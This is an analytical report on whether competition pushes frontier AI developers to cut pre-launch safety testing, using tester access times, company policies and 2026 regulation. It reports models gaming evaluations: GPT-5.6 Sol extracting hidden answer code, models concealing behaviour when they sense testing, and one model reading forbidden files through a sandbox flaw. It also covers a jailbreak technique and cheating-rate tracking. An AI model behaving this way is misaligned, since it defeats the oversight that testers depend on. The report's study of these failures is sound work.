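These figures give a rough estimate of what an eight-day lead, like Fable 5.2's, is worth. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI take in about $118 billion a year. If customers with 11 percent of that spending switch each year, customers who spend about $280 million a year will switch within eight days. If all of them choose the leader, when only half would have done so had the two companies been level, the lead is worth about $140 million in annual revenue.

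New spending may matter more because the market is growing fast. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about $1.9 billion every eight days in the third quarter. If a clear lead raised that increase by a tenth, it would add another $190 million, for a total of about $330 million.

The tenth is a guess, and the survey is old and counted companies rather than money. Many customers also use several suppliers and can move work between them without dropping any of them, which would make a lead more valuable. But revenue isn't profit, and both companies made operating losses in that quarter. The estimate is still useful for comparison, and comes to less than half a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue.

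A lead could also attract investors and researchers, who don't appear in these figures and may react more strongly than customers to who is first.

### Launch early or hold back

Developers have reason to launch early because prices fall and rivals are developing similar models in parallel. An early launch also brings user feedback sooner. Distillation is a reason to wait, because a model that nobody outside the company can use is very hard to distill.

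A developer can limit this exposure without giving up sales. It can hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or check more carefully who its customers are, as Anthropic says it now does for some kinds of account. Hiding the reasoning is worse for safety, because outside researchers can use visible reasoning to look for deception or cheating. Restricting a model to approved customers could make both distillation and misuse harder, but it gives little protection against distillation when the same underlying model is on general sale, as with Mythos and Fable.

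The developer can also keep its best model internal and use it to speed up its own research, so that competitors learn nothing from it. This removes the pressure to rush a launch, but tests tied to a launch then come too late for anything that goes wrong inside the company. Hidden progress may also make it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to slow down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

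For a developer that does want to sell its model, the strongest argument against hurrying is that it gains so little time. If Anthropic had tested Fable 5.2 for four more weeks, it would have launched 20 days after GPT-6.2 Astra instead of eight days before. If being behind costs as much per day as being ahead earns, the delay would have cost Anthropic roughly $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion in annual revenue, less than 2 percent of the total. To pay for themselves, the tests would have had to lower the chance of a $20 billion loss by 2.5 percentage points at the lower figure, or by 6 at the higher. A company would still launch without the extra tests if it expected them to find very little, or if it overestimated the value of being first, as the structural biologists did.

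## Whether leading or following AI developers test less

A leading AI developer could probably test a new model for a few extra weeks without losing much, but outside testers usually get three days to three weeks with a model before launch. Developers rarely publish how long their own staff test a model, so the length of outsiders' access is the best public measure of testing time.

Leaders and followers differ most clearly in what they publish. Developers well behind the leaders publish far less about their tests, and some publish nothing. Among the companies near the top, those that are behind don't reliably test or disclose less. Two of the best-known lapses were late reports on models that topped major rankings at launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

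### The record, launch by launch

Most of the access times in the table come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and testers' reports. An AI model did the research, and miclchen made spot checks and corrections. Other times come from the Future of Life Institute's surveys of developers, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI. The figure for Claude 4 is from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

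The third column shows the number of days since the most comparable recent launch by another company. Positions are rough judgments based on general rankings at the time. "Unknown" means none of these sources includes the detail. The later rows have more gaps partly because miclchen's list ends with GPT-5.5 and the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026.

| Launch | Position | Days since rival launch | Outside testers' access | Safety report |
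|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 20, 2025 | Following | 130 (o1 preview) | Unknown | Eight months later |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 24, 2025 | Following | 35 (R1) | About 1 week | With launch |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5, February 27, 2025 | Leading | 3 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 7 days | With launch |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | Leading | 26 (GPT-4.5) | 3–5 weeks, with a later version | 22 days later |
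| OpenAI o3, April 16, 2025 | Leading | 22 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 15 days to 3 weeks | With launch |
| Anthropic Claude 4, May 22, 2025 | Following | 36 (o3) | 1 week | With launch |
| xAI Grok 4, July 9, 2025 | Leading | 84 (o3) | Over 5 weeks, according to xAI | 42 days later |
| OpenAI GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | Leading | 29 (Grok 4) | 3 weeks | With launch |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | Following | 53 (GPT-5) | 7 days or less | With launch |
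| Google Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | Leading | 103 (GPT-5) | Unknown | With launch |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 19, 2025 | Following | 1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 2 weeks | With launch |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | Following | 6 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8 days | With launch |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | About level | 23 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Unknown | With launch |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | Following | 56 (GPT-5.2) | 3 working days to 1 week | With launch |
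| OpenAI GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Leading | Under 30 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 8 days to 3 weeks | With launch |
| DeepSeek V4, spring 2026 | Following | Unknown | Unknown | No risk tests found by June 3 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | Leading | About 47 (GPT-5.5) | Unknown | With launch |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, July 9, 2026 | Following | 30 (Fable 5) | Unknown | With a limited preview, 13 days earlier |
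| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1, September 1, 2026 | Leading | 54 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Unknown | With launch |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | Leading | 2 (Fable 5.1) | Unknown | With launch |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 23, 2026 | Following | 52 (Fable 5.1) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2, November 9, 2026 | Leading | 67 (GPT-6 Astra) | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, by November 17, 2026 | About level | 8 or less (Fable 5.2) | Unknown | Unknown |

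The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside tests of serious risks. Grok 4 is the only model in the table that clearly met this standard, based on xAI's own survey answer. GPT-5 came close. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, received a first version four weeks before launch and tested it for three weeks.

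Followers' testers mostly had about a week, while leaders' testers often had two or three. But five of the six followers with a known access time are Anthropic models, so the short times could reflect how Anthropic schedules its launches rather than its position in the race. OpenAI, by contrast, gave METR two weeks with a model launched a day after Gemini 3 Pro, and only one week with GPT-4.5, when OpenAI was ahead. Anthropic took the lead in June 2026, and its access times since then would help settle the question, but they are unknown.

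### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to The Decoder's summary of the article, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, and only days with o3. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, and that a current tester called this reckless. Other outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the same article and its mostly unnamed sources.

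One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months of testing. If that is right, a few days of testing could have missed them.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made it more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The article also criticized OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final models.

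Published accounts partly support the newspaper's report. METR said its work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini took "only three weeks", while according to OpenAI's system card it took 15 days. Some outside testers therefore had more than a few days, but far less than six months.

GPT-4 is also an unusual baseline. According to miclchen, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but never said how long each had access. Before GPT-4o launched in May 2024, outsiders tested successive versions for about ten weeks. That September, METR had access to the o1 preview for six days. OpenAI had no close follower in reasoning models at the time, though it may have feared one.

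Access times have risen and fallen since then. OpenAI gave METR one week with GPT-4.5, three weeks with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anthropic gave outside testers less time with a newer model in at least one case. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6.

### What testers can do in the time they get

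In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that testers say they are short of time, with some getting days instead of weeks. Many share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage limits. Good tests are also getting expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a realistic hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

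Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a short window changing a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model without one on February 5. It had already acknowledged giving testers "fairly short notice" with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

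*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that testers who start early to get longer access may examine a different model from the one the public gets, because developers keep changing models until shortly before launch.

More days of testing also don't help much if the model cheats. METR (2026) had unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final model, a version with safeguards removed and the model's unedited reasoning. It tried to measure the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that the model could complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

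The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three reliable. It relied partly on other test results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model wasn't dangerously capable.

Outside testers' independence is also limited. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it needs access to the companies' models. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies.

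*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also says that access across the field depends on the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch.

In September 2026, while it was in the lead, Anthropic left AISI, a UK government tester, out of the pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, based on a Financial Times report, says this was the first time AISI had missed an Anthropic model. Similar American organizations got access. Anthropic still used outside testers, and it reports in the system card that one of them saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

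Anthropic's reason for withholding its model from UK testing isn't public. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company had also paused some outside cybersecurity tests. Its models had recently broken into real systems during such tests, a possible reason unrelated to competition. Days later, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

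### Late reports from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and the model soon topped several rankings. The first model card, only six pages long, appeared on April 16. Google said it had tested the model, but that the release was experimental and full documentation would come when the model was generally available. But the public could already use the model, so the "experimental" label made little difference to anyone it might harm. Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking a public commitment on safety.

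Google told the Future of Life Institute that its longest-serving outside testers had three to five weeks to test the model. But the version Google named was a preview dated May 6, six weeks after the model's public release. The tests may therefore have taken place before general availability but after the public had begun using the model.

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, with no system card at all. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized this publicly, and an adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested for dangerous abilities. The card came out on August 20.

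xAI told the institute that outsiders had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks, longer than any other company in the survey reported. It also said they had finished before xAI's own staff began using the model widely. It didn't name the testers, so nobody outside can check the answer. If it is true, xAI gave outsiders the most time and still disclosed the results late.

Both companies published model cards promptly for their next major models. Google published its card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch, and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 is dated the day the model came out. Public criticism may have helped. Both companies' reporting improved without either one falling behind or pulling far ahead of its competitors.

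### Followers that publish little

DeepSeek published no comparable safety report with R1. It published its test results in September 2025, with the version of the R1 paper in the journal Nature. DeepSeek rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and higher with an added system that filters dangerous requests and answers. Anyone who downloads R1 can run it without that filter.

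That same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published much worse results. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, an updated R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The difference is too large to dismiss just because a US agency was comparing American products with a Chinese rival's.

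The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek was also testing its models internally for dangerous abilities such as hacking and copying themselves. The newspaper cited one unnamed person, and DeepSeek hadn't published the results. Even so, the report is a reason not to assume that developers who publish no test results have done no testing.

Little had changed by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of whether DeepSeek V4 could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking, and none for the models it examined from Alibaba and France's Mistral. China's Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5 before release. It published the model's score on a test of finding software flaws, but presented it as a measure of ability rather than risk.

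The leaders' reports are much fuller. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists probe the model for help with known weapons. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 unpublished virology questions, in simulated networks, and against widely used software. Several outside groups also ran their own tests. xAI's reporting is somewhere in between. Its hacking tests for Grok 4.1 consisted of two public benchmarks.

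Outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission once it is released. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its work on DeepSeek and Alibaba models as having "no company involvement", and METR's report on DeepSeek's R1 appeared 44 days after the model's launch. Outside tests can partly replace those the developer didn't run, but the developer can't recall the weights if the results are bad.

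### Did OpenAI hurry GPT-5.2?

After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 23 days after Google's model. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked to delay the launch to improve the model, but that executives had overruled them.

An OpenAI executive, Fidji Simo, told reporters at the launch that the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months. She said the code red had helped by concentrating resources, but wasn't the reason for launching that week. Both accounts may be true, since a company can bring forward the launch of a model that is nearly finished.

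The reports are good evidence that a rival's success affected the launch, but weaker evidence about safety, because the employees reportedly wanted time to improve the model, not to test it for danger. OpenAI published its system card at launch as usual. Bard is a stronger case because people whose job was to assess its risks objected to the launch.

### Models that developers delayed or restricted

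Developers have held models back despite competition. The most prominent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but didn't make generally available. Anthropic said in the model's system card that it decided this because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". It gave access to selected partners who would use the model to find and fix security flaws.

The restriction loosened quickly. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) says Anthropic started with about a dozen partners, added around 40 organizations and had reached 150 by June. A group of outsiders also got access to the model by guessing its web address.

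Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public that month, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking, but Fable 5 is meant to refuse the most dangerous requests. Anthropic had in effect delayed the public release of a model with at least similar underlying ability to Mythos Preview while it prepared the safeguards.

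OpenAI also staggered a release. It gave GPT-5.6 to a limited group on June 26, 2026, after talks with the US government, and to everyone else on July 9. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI had already tested the model's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release and would continue testing during the preview. OpenAI was the follower, launching a month after Fable 5, and it accepted another 13 days of being behind.

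The extra time didn't resolve every concern. Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that METR, Apollo and AISI all found signs that the model reasoned about being tested and concealed its behavior, but OpenAI still launched it.

By September, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all limiting their most capable hacking models to vetted users. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company also began monitoring for signs of misaligned behavior whenever the public uses the model with tools, which requires significant computing power. But in the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

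In November, OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that safety could slow them down further. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reports that OpenAI had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security, and that it might "slow down or hold back" even at a cost. It added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Mills also reports that many employees at both companies doubted that their strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that some feared executives would put profit first.

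A follower has also given up some ability for safety. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, and users can strip safeguards from a downloaded model more easily than they can teach it something missing from its training. But the previous model had scored only 33 percent, so the public still got a much stronger hacking tool. Moonshot's decision is little evidence of how thoroughly it tested for other dangers.

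### How to read the safety rankings

Safety rankings grade leading and following developers on one scale. In the latest one, the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top three as Anthropic with 2.66 (a C+), OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both a C). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

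Most of the indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) aren't about testing. The most relevant grade is for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside testing. According to the index's two-page summary, the three leaders each got a C+, Meta got a D+, and the other five got a D− or lower.

The graders could mostly judge only what companies disclose, so this is weaker evidence that followers test less than it looks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey. The institute says it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also found no company, whether ranked high or low, that had independent experts check its tests of dangerous abilities.

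Meta, a follower, is the most interesting exception. It rose from sixth place to fourth after releasing Muse Spark with a long safety report and tests by Apollo and others. Those tests ended before Meta's staff began using the model widely. OpenAI had the strongest risk assessment of the nine companies, but it finished its outside tests of GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use had begun.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

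| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two Google models' scores are further apart than those of GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, so one model's score can't represent its company. The results also measure how models behave rather than how much developers test them. One developer may test a model for months, find that it cheats and still release it, while another may train a well-behaved model and hardly test it.

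Model behavior can also change quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had seen in its setup. Less than five months later, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the models on Gray Swan's tracker. The two organizations use different tests, but such a large difference would be hard to explain by a change in how much testing OpenAI does.

### Company habits or competitive pressure?

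Followers publish less about their tests, but the main examples also differ from the leaders in country and size. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are Chinese. Chinese rules require tests of public chatbots, mainly for content that the government forbids, but the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rules on dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons. Mistral is European and much smaller than the leading American companies. A smaller company has fewer staff to test models and write long reports, whether or not it is in a race.

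A fairer test compares the same company in different competitive positions. Anthropic published a system card at launch both when it was behind in 2025 and when it was ahead in 2026. OpenAI did so when it led and again after Google and Anthropic overtook it. Google led with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but published its card late only for the first. A company's habits seem to affect disclosure more than its competitive position does. The claim that followers test less is therefore plausible for companies far behind, but has little support for those near the lead.

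The claim that the whole market tests less has better support, at least if the measure is outside testers' time per model. Automated tests and smaller updates may account for some of the decline, but probably not all of it. METR's periods with GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max add up to nine weeks at most, about a third of the time that testers reportedly had with GPT-4 alone. (METR is only one tester, so the comparison is rough.)

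A decline in testing time doesn't show that rivalry caused it, because investors also want frequent releases. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep improving their models to justify their valuations as they prepared to sell shares to the public. Some of that pressure would remain even if each company had no competitors.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that leaders test less because followers are close. OpenAI's o1 preview came closest to being a leader's launch with no close rival, yet METR had less time with it than with GPT-5, which came out when rivals were much closer. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview fits the claim better, since a company that believes it is well ahead is freer to wait. But Anthropic also held that model back because it was unusually dangerous, so its lead may not explain the decision.

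## Rules and agreements that change the reward for speed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to being more careful when it is well ahead than when a rival is close. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, it must delay the model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

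Company policies like this can change what a developer gains by launching early. Governments can also require tests or make developers pay for more of the damage they cause, and rivals can agree to wait for each other.

### When a rival's model lowers the bar

A safety framework with no exceptions sets a fixed minimum level of protection, while one with a competitor clause lets that minimum depend on what rivals do. OpenAI introduced such a clause in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) summarizes it: if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements."

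OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards in response to a rival, but only under certain conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival's system has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

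In the launch-date formula, the clause lowers D, the damage that a flawed launch would do. The argument is that a second risky model adds little to the danger from the first. Suppose one poorly protected model creates a 10 percent chance of a disaster this year, and a second raises it to 11 percent because most attackers would have used the first anyway. Holding back the second model would then lower the risk by only one percentage point, and its developer would lose customers.

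The first developer can now make the same argument. Withdrawing either company's model alone would reduce the risk from 11 percent to 10, while withdrawing both would reduce it to zero. Each company can point to the other's model, so neither takes responsibility for the remaining 9 points.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival's rate 3, OpenAI could drop to 4, but the rival couldn't use the same clause to go lower because it is already below OpenAI. So two companies with this clause can't keep lowering their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other. But the least careful developer still determines how low the others can go, and it may have no such clause.

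Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less noticed way. When its safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models. This is part of the ordinary assessment, and the clause's conditions don't apply to it.

The framework has also slowed OpenAI down. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development for two weeks, its first pause for safety reasons. OpenAI had judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the framework's highest level. The framework committed OpenAI to pausing at that level while it worked out further safeguards.

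### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic used to make a simpler promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that the original version committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. From 2024, however, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without them.

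On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the recommendations on its own. One executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation hadn't arisen yet.

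The current version makes one promise for when Anthropic leads and another for when its rivals are careful. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably powerful model can make a strong case for that model's safety, it will match or exceed their protections and delay its own models until it has done so. Neither promise applies when a close rival is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

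Anthropic's policy is a weaker restraint than OpenAI's clause. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has been careless before it can relax its safeguards, whereas Anthropic's promise to match its rivals applies only if it sees strong evidence that they are careful. Developers know fairly little about each other's unreleased models, and when Anthropic is uncertain, its policy usually allows it to carry on.

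Anthropic requires extra approval when the argument that its own models make little difference plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Its board and a separate oversight trust must then approve the risk report, along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors.

The change may affect other companies too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that critics concluded that if Anthropic can't make such a commitment, nobody else has to. This is the same problem of companies citing each other as justification, in this case for not making commitments.

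### Two weeks in June

The US government has no general power to approve AI models before release, but it interrupted two launches in June 2026.

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on June 2. It told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which ones qualify. It states that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a compulsory license. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

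Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to them for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers rather than sort them by nationality, so the order led to a shutdown after launch rather than a preview before it.

Its legal basis was export control law, which restricts sending sensitive technology to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of these powers against a particular advanced AI model. Commerce withdrew the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

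The threat of such a shutdown raises s, the share of the damage from a flaw that the developer bears, but it encourages testing only if testing makes a shutdown less likely. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had already spent thousands of hours on attacks against Fable's safeguards, working with the US government among others. It understood the order to concern a method of bypassing those safeguards that had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and the government's letter gave no details to check it against. But if the account is right, more testing would hardly have made the order less likely.

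On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies at the request of two White House offices, which Quartz (2026) identified as those for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month. Everyone else got access on July 9.

OpenAI described this limited preview as voluntary, and no specific law required it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI clearance, saying OpenAI didn't need any. However, the preview began two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI may not have felt very free to refuse.

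A delay before launch doesn't shrink a developer's lead if its rivals have to wait just as long. But these delays affected one company at a time, and a developer that skips the voluntary arrangement can gain up to a month. Clear criteria would also help, since Stern found that vague criteria hurt companies with the first medical device in a category. However, Forlini (2026) reported on August 4 that the White House planned to share the arrangement's details only with selected companies.

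### Publishing is not permission

Most laws on advanced AI models make developers disclose their tests rather than wait for someone to approve them.

| Rule | What a developer must do before or at release | Who can stop a launch |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce serious risks. Under the code, also send regulators a report | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but doesn't approve it in advance |
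| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report that summarizes the risk assessments and any outside testers' role | No state body. Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | No state body. Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | Nobody under the order, though export controls can cut off foreign users |

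The EU's rules come closest to making safety a condition of launch. Its testing duties for the most powerful models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to do in 2025. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they judge this themselves. They can also send an interim report at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later.

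The code does allow less testing for some models. A signatory can skip outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the full process, provided the signatory knows the earlier model well enough to compare them. Usually only the company that built a model will know it that well, so the exemption mostly helps companies updating their own models. It resembles the shortened approval process for generic drugs, except that a generic maker can show its product is chemically the same as the original.

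SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow the framework they publish. This makes their voluntary promises legally binding, subject to any exceptions written into the framework. But developers can choose which document to bring under the law. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly for these laws and keeps it separate from its Preparedness Framework, which it says can go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate documents. Developers' most far-reaching promises may therefore be the hardest to enforce.

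New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been close to a launch gate, even without an agency to approve each model. The governor agreed to sign the bill only with changes that made it similar to California's law, and the ban was dropped.

A duty to publish can still lengthen tests indirectly. If a company admits to a known danger in its report, regulators and people who sue later can use the admission, which raises s. Publishing also makes very thin testing embarrassing. But a company that tested for three days can comply by truthfully reporting three days of tests. There is little sign so far that SB 53 has changed behavior. Where the timing is known, American developers have published their 2026 reports alongside their models, but most did so in 2025 as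 well.

In its newsletter, OpenAI has called for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, before any launch report is due.

### Nine vaccine makers promise to wait

The best-known case of competitors agreeing not to rush comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. By September 2020, President Trump had suggested that a vaccine could be ready before the November election, and Russia had approved one, Sputnik V, before any large trial had tested it.

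On September 8, the heads of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi made a joint pledge. They would apply for approval or emergency authorization only after showing that their vaccine was safe and effective in a Phase III trial designed to satisfy expert regulators such as the FDA. In the formula, a pledge like this lowers h, the chance that a rival launches in a given week, until the trials are finished.

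The companies kept their word in the United States. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson each halted trials that autumn to investigate an unexplained illness, and both later resumed. Pfizer and BioNTech had planned a first look at their results after 32 infections but dropped that plan after talks with the FDA. On November 9, six days after the election, they announced results based on 94 infections. They applied on November 20, and the FDA authorized their vaccine on December 11 and Moderna's a week later. Merck abandoned its vaccine in January 2021 because it produced too weak an immune response.

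The pledge probably deserves little of the credit for this, because the FDA demanded the same evidence. In October, it told companies that they should follow at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose. The pledge may have mattered more as protection against the government authorizing a vaccine early, because officials would have had trouble finding a company willing to apply.

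The companies also promised to meet a standard of evidence rather than a date, so they could still race. They overlapped phases of testing and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, which saved months without dropping the final trial. AI developers have no equivalent of a Phase III trial, with a set number of cases and an independent board monitoring the results, so it would be much easier to dispute whether a developer had broken a similar pledge.

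### Sharing tests, or waiting together

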